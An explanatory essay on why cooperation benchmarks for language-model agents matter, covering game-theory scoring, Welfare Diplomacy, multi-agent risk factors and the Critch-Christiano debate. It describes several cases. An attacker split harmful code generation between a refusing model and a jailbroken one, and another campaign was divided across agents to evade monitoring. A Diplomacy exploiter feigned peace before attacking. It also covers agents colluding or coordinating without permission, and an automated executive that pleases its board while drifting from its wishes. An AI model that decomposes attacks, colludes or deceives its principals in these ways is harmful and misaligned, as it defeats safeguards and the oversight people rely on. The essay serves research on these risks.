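# Why cooperation benchmarks for language models matter for deployment and multi-agent risk

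## Cooperation between AI agents and how it is scored

A cooperation benchmark is a repeatable test that scores how well AI agents reach outcomes that are good for the group. An agent here is a language model that pursues a task over many steps, using tools and messages, usually on behalf of a person or organisation called its principal. Developers have mostly tested agents one at a time, but agents increasingly share codebases, markets and calendars with other agents. Agents that each behave acceptably alone can still produce a bad result together, and cooperation benchmarks are meant to measure that risk before the agents are deployed.

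Dafoe, Hughes and colleagues (2020) named the research field behind these tests and set its scope in *Open Problems in Cooperative AI*. They defined it as AI research that helps individuals, human or machine, find ways to improve their joint welfare. They argued that machine learning had focused too much on games like chess, go and two-player poker, where one side's gain is the other's loss and the players have no reason to cooperate. They also distinguished the field from alignment, which concerns whether one machine's goals match its principal's, because Cooperative AI deals with several principals whose wishes all count.

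### One lunch order, four agents

Suppose four colleagues order lunch from one restaurant, and each has an AI agent fill in a line of the shared basket. All four want the food to arrive before their meeting, and nobody gains if the order fails. But their interests conflict over the bill, which they will split equally.

*Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (Affonso, 2026) gives numbers for a situation of this kind, the diner's dilemma. A plain dish costs 5 and is worth 5 to the diner, while a fancy dish costs 15 and is worth 12. When four people split the bill equally, an agent that switches from plain to fancy gains 7 in value for its principal, who pays only 2.50 of the extra 10. If every agent looks after its own principal, they all order the fancy dish and each person pays 15 for a meal worth 12 to them, whereas they would all have broken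 even with the plain dish.

This is a mixed-motive setting, meaning the agents' interests partly agree and partly clash. It is also a social dilemma, the narrower case in which each agent gains by defecting (here, by ordering the fancy meal) yet all do worse if all defect than if all cooperate. Dafoe and colleagues place mixed motives in the broad middle between pure common interest and pure conflict, and think pure conflict is rare outside board games and the research based on them. No agent in the lunch example malfunctions, since each does roughly what its principal would have asked for.

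### Miscoordination, conflict and collusion

Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, sort failures among agents by whether the agents share a goal and whether cooperation between them is desirable in the first place. (They add seven risk factors, such as private information, that can bring the failures about.)

Miscoordination is failure to cooperate among agents that share a goal. For Hammond and colleagues, agents share a goal only if they rank all outcomes identically, so two agents that both want the same single prize do not qualify. If the four colleagues cared only about getting one lunch delivered, and two of their agents each pressed "submit" in the belief that the job was theirs, that would be miscoordination. In the report's own example, the researchers trained one GPT-3.5 model on the American rule of pulling right for an emergency vehicle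 and another on an Indian rule of pulling left. Either rule works if everybody follows it. Together the two models failed to clear a path in 31 of 40 simulations, compared with 2 of 40 for models without this training. The researchers deliberately trained the models on conflicting rules, and the models are long out of date, so the result shows how the failure works but is little evidence of how often it happens.

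Conflict is a failure to cooperate among agents whose goals differ. Hammond and colleagues use the word more broadly than people usually do, for any outcome in a mixed-motive setting that could have been better for some agent without being worse for the others. This includes overfishing as well as war, and it doesn't require a quarrel. One of their examples is an assistant that reserves a table at every restaurant in town within minutes so that its user can choose later. One such assistant is a nuisance, but if everyone has one, nobody can book a table.

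Collusion is cooperation among agents that harms others or breaks the rules they were given. Three of the lunch agents could collude by privately agreeing to order fancy while telling the fourth that everyone is having the plain dish. The standard example is a market, where buyers depend on sellers competing. German petrol stations began to adopt price-setting algorithms widely in 2017. Adoption raised margins by 28% in markets with two competitors, and by 9% across all markets with any competition. Hammond and colleagues take this as strong evidence that the algorithms adapted their prices to collude. Those algorithms were much simpler than language models, but the case shows a problem for designers of cooperation tests, because a test that awards points for cooperating will give a cartel a high score.

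### Two games

Much of this area's vocabulary comes from small games in which two players choose at the same time, neither knowing the other's choice. Two such games are enough for most purposes. In each cell below, the first player's payoff is listed first.

| Choices | Prisoner's Dilemma | Stag Hunt |
|---|---|---|
| Both cooperate (both hunt the stag) | 3, 3 | 4, 4 |
| Only the first cooperates | 0, 5 | 0, 3 |
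| Only the second cooperates | 5, 0 | 3, 0 |
| Neither cooperates (both take a hare) | 1, 1 | 3, 3 |

In the Prisoner's Dilemma, if the other agent cooperates, an agent gets a payoff of 5 by defecting and 3 by cooperating. If the other agent defects, it gets 1 by defecting and 0 by cooperating. Defecting gives the higher payoff in both cases, so two agents that each follow their own payoff both defect and get 1 each. This outcome is a Nash equilibrium, meaning that neither agent can gain by changing only its own choice. Mutual cooperation would give each agent 3, so moving to it would be a Pareto improvement (a change that makes someone better off and no one worse off), but both agents would have to change their choices.

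The lopsided outcome, 5 for one agent and 0 for the other, has no Pareto improvement, because any change would leave the agent with 5 worse off. A test that measured only missed Pareto improvements would therefore not detect one agent exploiting another in every round.

In the Stag Hunt, two hunters can bring down a stag only together, while either can catch a hare alone. The game has two Nash equilibria, both stag and both hare. Both hunters do better with the stag, and an agent that expects its partner to hunt the stag has no reason to choose the hare. An agent that doubts its partner may still choose the hare. If a shared stag is worth 4 to each hunter, a hare 3 and a failed stag hunt 0, hunting the stag has the higher expected payoff only when the partner's probability of joining is above three quarters. Dafoe and colleagues point out that talk can settle a Stag Hunt, since an agent that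 says it will hunt the stag, and is believed, does best by hunting it. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, talk doesn't change the payoffs, which still favor defection, so the agents need something stronger, such as a binding promise to cooperate if and only if the other does.

### Scoring acts and scoring outcomes

The simplest score counts acts. *Super-additive Cooperation in Language Model Agents* (2025) defines the cooperation rate after *r* rounds as

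$$p_c = \frac{1}{r}\sum_{i=1}^{r}\mathbb{I}(\text{action}_i = \text{cooperate}),$$

where the indicator is 1 for a round in which the agent cooperated and 0 otherwise. It is just the share of cooperative choices.

Now take a model that cooperates 70% of the time and pair it with a copy of itself, each copy choosing independently. Both cooperate in 49% of rounds, exactly one does in 42%, and neither does in 9%. In the Prisoner's Dilemma the pair's average joint earnings are

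$$0.49 \times 6 + 0.42 \times 5 + 0.09 \times 2 = 5.22,$$

or 87% of the possible 6. In the Stag Hunt they are

$$0.49 \times 8 + 0.42 \times 3 + 0.09 \times 6 = 5.72,$$

or about 72% of the possible 8. The same cooperation rate goes with a loss of 13% in one game and 28% in the other.

In the Stag Hunt, two copies that each cooperate 70% of the time earn less between them than two copies that never hunt the stag, which would earn 6. With these payoffs, the pair earns more than 6 only if each copy hunts the stag more than 75% of the time. A developer who raised a model's rate from zero to 50% could therefore report a large gain in cooperation even though the pair's earnings had dropped from 6 to 5.

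The result also depends heavily on the assumption that the two copies choose independently. Copies of one model tend to do the same thing in the same situation. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) reports that 18 of 30 agents that started work at the same moment gave their branch of a shared codebase the same name. If the two copies always matched, both cooperating 70% of the time and both failing to cooperate the rest of the time, they would earn 4.8 of 6 in the Prisoner's Dilemma (80%) and 7.4 of 8 in the Stag Hunt (about 93%). The Stag Hunt, rather than the Prisoner's Dilemma, would then have the smaller loss, even though the cooperation rate is unchanged.

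A benchmark designer has to decide whether to score acts or outcomes. Acts are easy to count and provide evidence about the agent itself. Principals care about outcomes, but these also depend on the partner, the game and luck.

Yadav, Black and Sourbut (2026), in *More Capable, Less Cooperative?*, measured both how often agents helped each other and how many tasks their group completed, and found that a model could do well on the first and poorly on the second. Ten copies of a model worked for 20 rounds on tasks that each needed four pieces of information, most of them held by other agents. Agents faced no penalty for asking or answering. A simple program that always asked, always answered and handed in finished work at once completed about 204 tasks, which the researchers took as the ceiling. GPT-4.1-mini answered 77% of the requests it received, yet its group reached only 5.8% of the ceiling.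 GPT-5-mini answered only 45%, and its group reached 38.6%. Counting only helpful acts would rank GPT-4.1-mini well above GPT-5-mini. But GPT-4.1-mini was bad at the rest of the job, and handed in only 11% of the tasks for which it already held every piece.

Even a group total doesn't show how the payoff was divided. If one agent earns 5 and the other earns 0, the total is 5, close to the maximum of 6 from mutual cooperation. Yadav and colleagues also report how evenly the finished tasks were spread across agents, which reveals some of this inequality.

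### The families of test

**Matrix games** are the games in the table and similar ones, played once or repeatedly. Affonso ran 25 models through 38 of them. The prompt describes the payoffs in words and labels the options with neutral letters so that the word "cooperate" cannot influence the choice. In most of the games, the prompt also states in advance that there will be ten rounds and includes the full history of play. The recorded choices show how often a model cooperates (the cooperation rate), how often both players cooperate in the same round, and how often a model forgives or retaliates after the other player defects.

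Repetition matters because it lets agents reward and punish one another. The Prisoner's Dilemma has no cooperative equilibrium when played once but has several when played indefinitely. If agents know which round is last, they can't be punished for defecting in it, and round-by-round records show which models respond to that. Gemini 3 Pro cooperated more than half the time through round nine and never in round ten, while Claude Opus 4.6 still cooperated in 57% of final rounds. An average over all ten rounds would have hidden this difference. Matrix games are also convenient for scoring because the best possible result is known exactly, so any shortfall can be calculated.

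**Simulated societies** place agents in a scenario described in ordinary language, where they can bargain, complain, and make and break promises. In GovSim, which Hammond and colleagues describe, groups of agents share a fishery, a pasture or a limit on pollution, and the main measure is whether the resource survives. Even the most advanced of the 15 models in the 2024 GovSim study sustained the resource only 54% of the time. The contest in *Evaluating Generalization Capabilities of LLM-Based Agents in Mixed-Motive Scenarios Using Concordia* (2025) used 14 held-out text scenarios from Concordia, a framework for such simulations.

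Some language-based tests are smaller and closer to office life. In Microsoft's *SocialReasoning-Bench*, agents arrange meetings and haggle in a marketplace on behalf of a principal, against a counterparty with its own goals and private information. The benchmark holds agents to duties like those of an attorney or an estate agent, and scores the outcome separately from the care the agent took. The separate scores proved useful because, according to Microsoft, some agents reached reasonable outcomes through fragile, lucky processes, while others negotiated diligently and achieved little.

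**Shared work tasks** give a group of agents a job and assess what they produce. Yadav and colleagues' information exchange is a simple example. Anthropic ran a more complex one, in which groups of 10 to 80 agents had twelve hours to build a playable text game. Anthropic recorded what fraction of proposed code changes were merged into the main version, and how much of the code in each agent's files came from other agents. The second measure helps to interpret the first, because agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Mythos Preview got most of their changes merged largely by keeping to their own files, which left little to clash over. Other tests in the same series recorded how often a group of four picked the right option when the facts needed to choose it were split among its members, and whether agents with incompatible instructions ended their dispute by force, by giving up or by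 a truce.

Work tasks resemble deployment most closely, but their scores are the hardest to interpret because a group can fail for reasons unrelated to cooperation. For example, all of Anthropic's text games were bad, however the agents organised themselves. Yadav and colleagues addressed this problem by automating half of the exchange. When software sends all the requests, the agent's main remaining job is to answer them, so a shortfall points to withholding. A shortfall points to incompetence if software answers all the requests instead, and in that condition GPT-4.1-mini still reached only 14.4% of the ceiling.

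### Capability and propensity

An agent may be able to cooperate and still not do it. Capability is what an agent can do, while propensity is what it tends to do when it has several options. Asking a model to explain why both players in a stag hunt should hunt the stag tests its capability. Its propensity shows in what it chooses when nobody has asked it to demonstrate cooperation.

*Capability Is Not Propensity* (Shah, Kartik and Karkar, 2026) is a small test of the difference between what a model can do and what it tends to do, using ten invented local disputes over matters like bike lanes and the siting of a shelter. When asked outright for a fair compromise, the Claude models scored at or near the top of the scale. The researchers then asked seven models to write for one side, first as honest advocacy and then with the sharpest framing, brief caveats and less room for the opposition.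 The second request lowered the score for preserving the other side's concerns by 1.67 points on a five-point scale and raised the score for manipulation by 1.17. Claude Haiku refused or redirected every blatant request to fake a consensus, but its scores worsened as much as any model's under the milder pressure, so a test made up only of blatant requests would have missed the problem. The results show that a model can write a fair compromise when asked and still treat the other side less fairly under pressure. However, this is a pilot with a Claude model as the main judge, and it covers one model writing for one user, with no second agent present.

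Affonso's data suggest that in games between players, too, a model's skill is a poor guide to how much it cooperates. The 25 models scored similarly on coordination and on strategic depth, the ability to reason about what others will do, but their cooperation ranged from 1.5% for GPT-5 Nano to 71.5% for Claude Opus 4.6.

The models at the two ends of that range faced different opponents, however. Claude Opus 4.6 played only against fixed programs, such as one that copies the other player's last move, while GPT-5 Nano also played against other models. Opus 4.6 cooperated in 93% of rounds after its opponent had cooperated and in under 5% after a defection, so its 71.5% rate depends partly on its opponents and would drop against ones that defected more often. There is still a real difference between the models, because GPT-5 Nano cooperated in about 2% of rounds even after the other side had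 cooperated.

### Self-play and cross-play

Self-play means testing a model with copies of itself, and cross-play means testing it with different models. Self-play costs less, and its results are easier to compare across developers. But its scores can overstate how well a model cooperates with other models, because copies share habits that those models lack.

*Coding Agents Are Zero-Shot Coordinators* (Chirra, Nakahashi and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from Overcooked V2, a cooking game in which the players share one score. On one kitchen layout, older agents that had learned by playing with copies of themselves scored 172 with their training partners but 36 with agents from a separate run of the same training, because each run had settled on its own arbitrary conventions. Claude Fable 5.1, which wrote its strategy as a computer program, scored 200 with partners from the same run and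 196 with partners from separate runs. Pairing separate runs of one method is a milder test than pairing different developers' models, but the paper also reports that the programs worked together across model families. On another layout, however, the score for programs by Claude Opus 5 dropped from 209 to 120 when separate runs were paired.

A team that mixes two models can do at least as well as a team made up of only the weaker one. *Sparks of Cooperative Reasoning* (2026) tested models on Hanabi, a cooperative card game in which players see everyone's cards except their own. Teams of only Grok 3 Mini averaged 14.9 points, and teams of only o4-mini averaged 11.3. Teams with one Grok 3 Mini and the rest o4-mini tended to score between the two, though the study calls this evidence preliminary.

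In both of those games the players want the same thing. When players' interests conflict, one uncooperative partner can end the cooperation seen in self-play. In *How a Cooperative-Override Circuit Suppresses Nash Play in Large Language Models* (2026), the larger models cooperated in every round of the Prisoner's Dilemma, both with copies of themselves and with one another. Paired with a small model that defected, each of them ended up in mutual defection. Their self-play score of 100%, though accurate, did not predict this.

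## The case for testing cooperation before deployment

Much of the case for running these tests before release comes from researchers connected with the Cooperative AI Foundation, which supports work in the field and published the report by Hammond and colleagues. They argue, roughly, that agents will meet in large numbers and that individually safe agents may not be safe as a group. They also argue that copies of one model tend to fail in the same way at the same time, and that conventions and dependence are hard to undo once agents are in use. In their view, a score obtained before release therefore helps because the developer can still easily pick another model, retrain the current one or limit where it runs.

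### Agents will meet

Groups of advanced agents were rare when Hammond and colleagues wrote in February 2025, and many of those in use worked in controlled settings such as automated warehouses. The researchers expected this to change because agents that act and adapt on their own have a competitive advantage over systems that wait for a person. Software is also easy to copy, so a developer can train a model once and run millions of instances of it.

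*Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a study for the Australian government's industry department, describes organisations that by August 2026 were already using agents to answer customers and write production code. Some agents were dealing with unknown counterparties on the open internet. The premise that deployed agents will interact with each other now needs little defence, but it is still unclear how many of these interactions will be between agents of different principals. The difference matters because a firm that runs both sides of an exchange can change either side when something goes wrong.

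### Safe agents, unsafe group

A property composes if a group has it whenever every member has it. Writing only in English composes, but keeping to a budget does not, because ten agents that each stay under a $100 limit can together spend close to $1,000 of a principal's money.

In *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents*, an essay the foundation published in August 2026, Anderson writes that many safety properties resemble the budget. A group may lack corrigibility (readiness to accept correction or shutdown) even though each member has it, and it may have dangerous capabilities that no member has. Anderson interprets several security incidents of the past year this way, including one in which hackers split an espionage campaign into harmless-looking pieces for separate Claude agents.

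In an experiment that Hammond and colleagues describe, Jones and colleagues (2024) measured how much combining two models increased an attacker's capabilities. They paired Claude 3 Opus, a capable model that refused harmful requests, with a weaker Llama 2 model whose safeguards they had bypassed. The attacker gave Claude the difficult but harmless parts of a job and Llama 2 the easy but harmful parts. Each model alone produced the vulnerable code the attacker wanted in under 3% of attempts, while the combination succeeded in 43%. Llama 2 was safe only because it was incompetent, so this is not quite a case of two well-behaved agents going wrong together. But testing each model alone would have missed most of the risk.

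Small errors can also compound. Hammond and colleagues had GPT-3.5 repeatedly rewrite 100 news articles in different styles and checked after each rewrite whether the text still supported correct answers to ten factual questions. Accuracy fell from about 96% to under 60% by the eighth rewrite. If the loss was spread evenly, each rewrite removed only about 6% of the remaining accuracy, since 0.96 × 0.94⁸ is roughly 0.59. A developer who tested a single rewrite might have found that loss acceptable. A current model would probably lose less per rewrite than GPT-3.5, which is old, but the losses would still compound.

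Hammond and colleagues argue that capable agents can produce arbitrarily bad outcomes even when each is aligned with its own principal, however similar their objectives are. They don't estimate how often this will happen. Their claim also covers losses of very different sizes, from a war to the diner's dilemma, in which people who split a bill overspend on lunch.

A group of agents does not always perform differently from its members working separately. Anthropic gave 45 agents a shared forum and asked them to find vulnerabilities in 15 open-source projects, with peer review and a separate agent as arbiter. By Anderson's reading of the results, the group found about as many vulnerabilities per token processed as agents working separately. He expects coordination to matter more in a real attack, where many agents can act before the defenders respond.

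The evidence supports the modest claim that a developer can't infer how a group will behave from tests of its members. That is enough to justify testing groups. In the essay *When AIs Become Unruly Swarms*, Bariach and Harry Law (2026) go further and argue that safety will depend on the world the agents share, which puts some of the problem outside any model.

### Copies that fail together

Hammond and colleagues expect a few similar models to power most agents, because only wealthy developers can afford to train the best ones. Those developers also train on overlapping data. Agents' failures may therefore be correlated, which a test of one agent can't detect.

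Suppose a model fails in 1% of unusual situations, and two firms each run 100 copies of it. At the first firm, the copies face unrelated situations, so there is a 63% chance that at least one fails but practically no chance that they all do. At the second firm, all the copies face the same situation at once and respond identically, so there is a 99% chance that none fail and a 1% chance that all 100 do. Both firms should expect one failure on average, and testing a single agent would give the same 1% failure rate for both, even though only the second firm has to plan for all its copies failing at once.

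Anderson applies this to misalignment that appears only in certain contexts. An agent might behave well nearly everywhere but start pursuing a bad goal when it encounters a particular text or pressure. That goal could then spread from agent to agent through messages, or reach many agents directly, for instance through something in a shared codebase. If he is right, a developer can't rest its safety case on evidence that its models have no stable hidden goal, because a sudden shared failure can happen without one. He advises having a different model monitor the agents, ideally one from another family.

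The evidence on spread is thin. Anderson cites experiments by Papadopoulos and colleagues (2026), who found the risk easy to mitigate for now. He suggests this may partly reflect how hard it is to simulate realistic spread. He may be right, but the same reply could be made to any reassuring result. It should also make defenders of pre-release testing uneasy, because if a simulation is too unrealistic to show that the risk is low, it is also weak evidence that the risk is high.

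### The seven risk factors

Hammond and colleagues list seven risk factors, each of which can lead to miscoordination, conflict or collusion. The factors overlap, and the list is not meant to be complete.

| Risk factor | How it leads to failure |
|---|---|
| Information asymmetries | One agent knows something that another needs, and either cannot pass it on or gains by hiding or distorting it. |
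| Network effects | Errors and malicious instructions travel along the links between agents, so a small local change can alter the whole network. |
| Selection pressures | Training, customers and competition favour whichever agents do best on some measure, and these may be the aggressive or deceitful ones. |
| Destabilising dynamics | Agents adapt to each other's adaptations, which can produce feedback loops, cycles or sudden shifts. |
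| Commitment and trust | Agents that cannot bind themselves to a promise miss deals that would help both sides, while agents that can bind themselves can also make credible threats. |
| Emergent agency | Agents that are narrow or harmless alone form a group that behaves as if it had goals or abilities of its own. |
| Multi-agent security | A network of agents gives attackers more points of entry and lets them divide an attack among many agents. |

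Information asymmetry can prevent mutually beneficial trades even when every agent reasons well. Suppose an agent is selling an item that is worth nothing to the seller, and knows only that the buyer values it at either 40 or 100, with equal probability. Pricing the item at 40 guarantees a sale and earns 40, while pricing it at 100 earns 50 on average because it sells half the time. The agent therefore asks for 100, and half the time there is no sale, even though any price between 0 and 40 would have benefited both sides. Hammond and colleagues point out that such failures come from incentives, so general advances in AI may not remove them.

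A test with two agents can reproduce that example. Selection pressures are harder to test because they work over time. In an experiment by Vallinder and Hughes (2024), which Hammond and colleagues summarise, populations of agents played a repeated social dilemma over several generations, and each new generation could inherit the strategies that had done well. Cooperation stayed at around 80–90% among Claude agents. Among GPT-4 agents it began at about 70% and fell, and among Gemini agents it was volatile and often below 60%. All three models are old, but a test of only the first generation of agents could not have shown the decline among GPT-4 agents.

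Destabilising dynamics require many agents interacting over time. The usual example is the flash crash of 6 May 2010, when the American stock market lost about $1 trillion in 15 minutes as high-frequency trading programs reacted to the market and to one another. Later studies concluded that the programs contributed to the crash but did not cause it. Emergent agency has the least evidence of the seven factors. Hammond and colleagues call the discussion of it speculative, and it is the only factor for which they offer no case study.

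### Why before release

The claim that habits and dependence become harder to change after release rests mostly on analogy. Hammond and colleagues compare the protocols that agents will use with social media, where users stay on a platform because everyone else is there, even if a newcomer offers better features. They also note that when many services depend on one model, a single update to it may break or connect a vast number of applications. Open-source agents are a more direct case, since the developer may be unable to restrain them after release.

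Models do not seem to become much harder to change after deployment. Anthropic alone published system cards for Claude Opus 5 in July 2026, Fable 5.1 in September and Fable 5.2 in November, and a bad habit in one model does not necessarily carry over to the next. The arrangements people make around the models last longer, such as message formats, contracts and staff cuts that assume the agents will do the work. The premise that deployment makes problems harder to fix is more convincing for these arrangements than for an agent's dispositions, but testing the model tells a developer less about them.

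If models are easier to change before release, benchmark scores can guide those changes. A firm can compare two candidate models. A developer can train agents in settings that reward cooperation, making the settings harder as the agents improve. Testers can set traps, such as implying that nobody is watching, to see whether an agent defects against its partners. Regulators could use the results too. Hammond and colleagues note that evaluations of single models already help determine how closely authorities scrutinise a system, as under Article 51 of the EU's AI Act, and they think robust multi-agent tests could inform similar decisions.

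### Welfare Diplomacy

In *Welfare Diplomacy* (2023), Mukobi, Erlebach and colleagues, including Lewis Hammond, made an early attempt to score language models on cooperation. They hoped a good benchmark would speed up progress on cooperation, as earlier benchmarks had for other machine-learning skills.

The research began with Diplomacy, a board game in which seven players, each running a European power in the early twentieth century, negotiate in private and fight over territories called supply centres. The first player to take 18 centres wins. Because only one player can win, the total payoff is fixed and no outcome is a Pareto improvement on another, so the seven players have nothing to gain as a group by cooperating. Alliances form at the expense of whoever is left out, and skilled players put much of their effort into deception, so training models on the game would teach them to betray.

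Games in which everybody shares one goal, such as Hanabi and Overcooked, don't test negotiation or commitment, because the players have nothing to bargain over and no reason to break a promise. Mukobi and colleagues wanted a game in which all players could gain by working together and cooperating took more skill than betraying. They also wanted the players to disagree about which of several good outcomes to choose, and to risk all ending up worse off if they couldn't agree.

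Their solution was to change how players score. Each winter, a player receives welfare points equal to the number of supply centres it controls minus the number of military units it has. The game lasts a fixed number of years, nobody wins, and each player tries to collect as many points as it can. A country with five centres and five armies earns nothing that year. If it disbands four armies, it earns four points, but its neighbours may then be tempted to invade.

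The researchers proved that peace can be a Nash equilibrium on a simplified board with at least six players. Everyone disarms in an agreed year, and if anyone cheats, the others seize the cheat's centres. Agreeing to disarm earlier is better for everyone but demands more cooperation, because the players must be able to organise a punishment after disarming. The proof excludes disarming two years before the end, which leaves too little time to punish a cheat.

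To score a group, Mukobi and colleagues took each player's average points per year, *u*, and calculated the geometric mean across the seven players:

$$W = \left(\prod_{i=1}^{7} u_i\right)^{1/7}.$$

If all seven players earn 3 points a year, *W* is 3. If six earn 3.5 and the seventh earns nothing, the total is still 21, but *W* is zero. The score therefore reflects the exploitation of one player.

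GPT-4 scored highest when it played against copies of itself. Claude 2.0 also beat random play, but many of the other agents did not. The researchers then added an exploiter that played like the peaceful GPT-4 agents until the others had cut their forces to ten or fewer units in total, or until three years had passed, whichever came first. It then switched to a program trained for conquest, and later disarmed again to collect its points. A single exploiter could gain at the others' expense. The victims disarmed next to openly aggressive neighbours and kept attributing peaceful motives to them long after the attacks had begun.

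The experiment was small, with five games per condition and only one game for each set of exploiters. But it showed that a group can score well because none of its members has met an aggressor. Mukobi and colleagues concluded that the models could not punish defectors, though the models' equilibrium of early disarmament depends on being able to do so.

The models of 2023 are long out of date, and newer tests such as GovSim and Microsoft's SocialReasoning-Bench have replaced the benchmark for some purposes. Mukobi and colleagues had called for more realistic and varied tests in which different kinds of agents play together. They also left two problems unsolved. Developers might tune a model to the benchmark so that it looks more cooperative in testing than it is in use, and nobody knew how to give agents cooperative skills without also helping them collude against their human overseers.

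### What developers test now

A system card is a developer's report of the tests it ran on a new model. In August 2026 Anderson found almost nothing in system cards about how models behave with other agents. The two exceptions he named were Vending-Bench Arena, a simulation in which agents run competing vending-machine businesses, and a set of basic multi-agent capability tests in the card for Claude Opus 5.

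That Anthropic card lists "multi-agent orchestration" among its capability tests, next to agentic search. In orchestration, one agent normally divides a task among helpers and assembles their work. The agents are all supposed to share a goal, so a good result is, at most, evidence about miscoordination. It doesn't show how the model behaves when another principal's agent has a different goal.

Later cards suggest that the subject has become more important, at least at Anthropic. In its September card for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, Anthropic raised its assessment of the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment from "very low" to "low", citing greater uncertainty after recent disclosures about how models had behaved in cybersecurity evaluations. The incidents of that kind that Anderson discusses included agents coordinating without permission. The November card for Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2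 appears to include a test related to swarms, since *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) discusses one of its alignment sections under the heading "The Anti-Swarm".

Anderson's finding also predates the releases of Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6.2 Astra and Gemini 4, so it doesn't cover what their developers tested.

Even a developer willing to test cooperation faces obstacles that don't arise when testing a single model. Hammond and colleagues point out that researchers are still working out which chains of events these tests should look for. Rival companies may also need to test their agents against each other before release, which could expose commercially sensitive products. Hammond and colleagues suggest that AI safety institutes or the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, could arrange these joint tests.

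### What the Australian study asks of organisations

Reid and colleagues argue that what an organisation that deploys agents can do depends on how much governance the interacting agents share. They distinguish three tiers. In the first, one organisation governs every agent, as when an insurer runs its own claims-processing pipeline. In the second, several organisations bring agents into a shared marketplace or platform under agreed rules. The third is the open internet, where no central authority governs the agents.

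They ask an organisation to work out which tier a system belongs to and which controls suit the risks at that tier, and then to decide whether to deploy it. They also ask the organisation to keep governing the system afterwards and to recognise what it can't control. For example, an insurer can halt its own claims pipeline, but it can't halt another party's agent that has learned to extract payments from the insurer's agent.

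The study makes no policy recommendations and does not commit the Australian government to any course of action. It lists multi-agent evaluation among the gaps in method that affect the controls, and it does not assume that an organisation can simply look up a cooperation score. The advice on deployment therefore depends on tests that researchers have yet to develop properly.

### Whether a test can stand in for a population

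The weakest premise in this case is that what happens in a test resembles what will happen among the agents a model later meets. Hammond and colleagues acknowledge that a simulation has to be faithful enough to be predictive and simple enough to run, and that simulating a large population of the most advanced agents would cost too much. They suggest training smaller models to act as proxies in a restricted domain, but this would require evidence that the proxies behave like the originals. The real partners will also vary more than those in any test, and will change their behaviour in response to the new model.

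How far a fault spreads also depends on how many partners each agent has. Suppose a test shows that a faulty instruction passes from one agent to 9% of the agents it deals with. If each agent deals with 10 new partners, each affected agent passes the fault to 0.9 others on average, and the fault dies out after reaching about 10 agents in all. If each deals with 20, the average is 1.8. The tenth round of spreading would then reach more than 350 new agents on average, and the fault would keep spreading until it ran short of new agents to reach. The model and the 9% rate are the same in both cases, but the developer does not know the number of partners before release, and it may rise afterwards.

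A pre-release test can still measure that 9%, show which of two models passes on fewer faults under the same conditions, and reveal failures that nobody had thought of. A bad result is more useful than a good one, because agents that exploit each other in a simple simulation have a real weakness, while a good result applies only to the partners, number of agents and time span tested.

Those who argue for testing before deployment also recommend precautions during it. To guard against correlated failures, Hammond and colleagues propose that developers release new models and updates gradually and monitor the network as well as the individual agents. Monitors could record what share of traffic runs between AI systems and which agents have become central to it. If behaviour crosses a set threshold, operators could pause interactions, as stock exchanges halt trading, or return the agents to an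 earlier strategy. In the example above, an operator would count how many further agents each affected agent reaches and stop adding partners well before that number got to one.

Staged release exposes a model to the real partners that a test lacks, but it has limits. A developer can't recall a model whose weights anyone can download. Monitoring each agent separately can also fail when an attacker divides a harmful task into harmless parts, as Makins and colleagues demonstrated in work that Anderson cites. Each stage also adds to the dependence that was a reason to test early, so reversing the release gets harder as the evidence improves.

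The tiers that Reid and colleagues describe suggest a sensible order for the stages. A firm could begin with agents it alone governs, where it can see every message and stop the whole system, and move to shared platforms only when the other members have agreed who may stop the system. No one can do that on the open internet, so a firm that sends its agents there has to rely much more on what it learned beforehand.

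## The view that capable, aligned agents will cooperate anyway

Some alignment researchers expect most of these failures to disappear if developers can get an AI system to do what its own principal wants, a problem they are already working on. Conflict, in Hammond and colleagues' broad sense, always means that the agents missed a Pareto improvement, and an agent clever enough to see one can propose it. In the lunch order, an agent that foresaw four orders of the fancy dish could suggest that each colleague pay for their own meal. Everyone would then order the plain dish and end up 3 better off without any agent having to be generous.

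Alignment strengthens the argument. People seldom want a war or a depleted fishery, so an agent that wants what its principal wants will try to avoid them too, and will ask the principal when it isn't sure. If cooperation needs new techniques, aligned agents can help invent them. On this view, researchers should work on single-agent alignment rather than cooperation tests.

Clifton, Martin and DiGiovanni (2022), in *When does technical work to reduce AGI conflict make a difference?*, credit Allan Dafoe with a name for the part of this view that concerns ability. His "super-cooperative AGI hypothesis" is that sufficiently advanced AI will be extremely good at cooperating with other advanced AI. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, means AI that can do roughly the full range of human intellectual work.)

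### Critch's story and Christiano's reply

The best-known statement of this view is in the comments on Andrew Critch's *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (2021). In the post, Critch, an AI safety researcher, imagined companies buying software that manages a business better than people can. Firms that don't buy it fall behind their competitors, so nearly all of them automate. The automated firms trade with each other faster than regulators can follow, and keep producing until they have used up the farmland, water and air that people need.

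Critch told several versions of the story. Software replaces the managers first in one and the engineers first in another, but the ending is always the same. He called such a process robust and agent-agnostic because it doesn't much matter which agent takes which step. His everyday example is a group walking to a restaurant. If one person wanders off, the rest carry on and that person catches up. It can be easier to talk the whole group out of going than just one person. Similarly, Critch thought that aligning or shutting down particular systems might not be enough, and that people would also have to ease the competition between them.

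Paul Christiano, who helped develop the training of AI on human feedback, replied that the systems in the story were simply misaligned. He argued that an aligned firm would also automate and trade at full speed, but would use the proceeds for its shareholders. He asked why an aligned chief executive wouldn't explain the danger to the board. Critch answered that the board would already have told its automated executive to stop checking in, because check-ins slowed the company. The executive might warn that its decisions would drift from what the board wanted, but the board would reply that "done is better than perfect". Every board would want the others to stop, but none would manage to arrange it.

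Christiano thought such an executive was clearly misaligned, because it kept the board happy from one decision to the next while drifting away from what the board really wanted. "The story is risky precisely to the extent that these systems are misaligned," he wrote. Critch preferred to treat alignment as a matter of degree, and warned against rounding a number close to 1 up to 1, since 0.9999 multiplied by itself a million times is practically zero. Christiano was content to talk in degrees, but he thought the systems in the story were far from aligned, because they knew they could serve their principals much better and didn't care.

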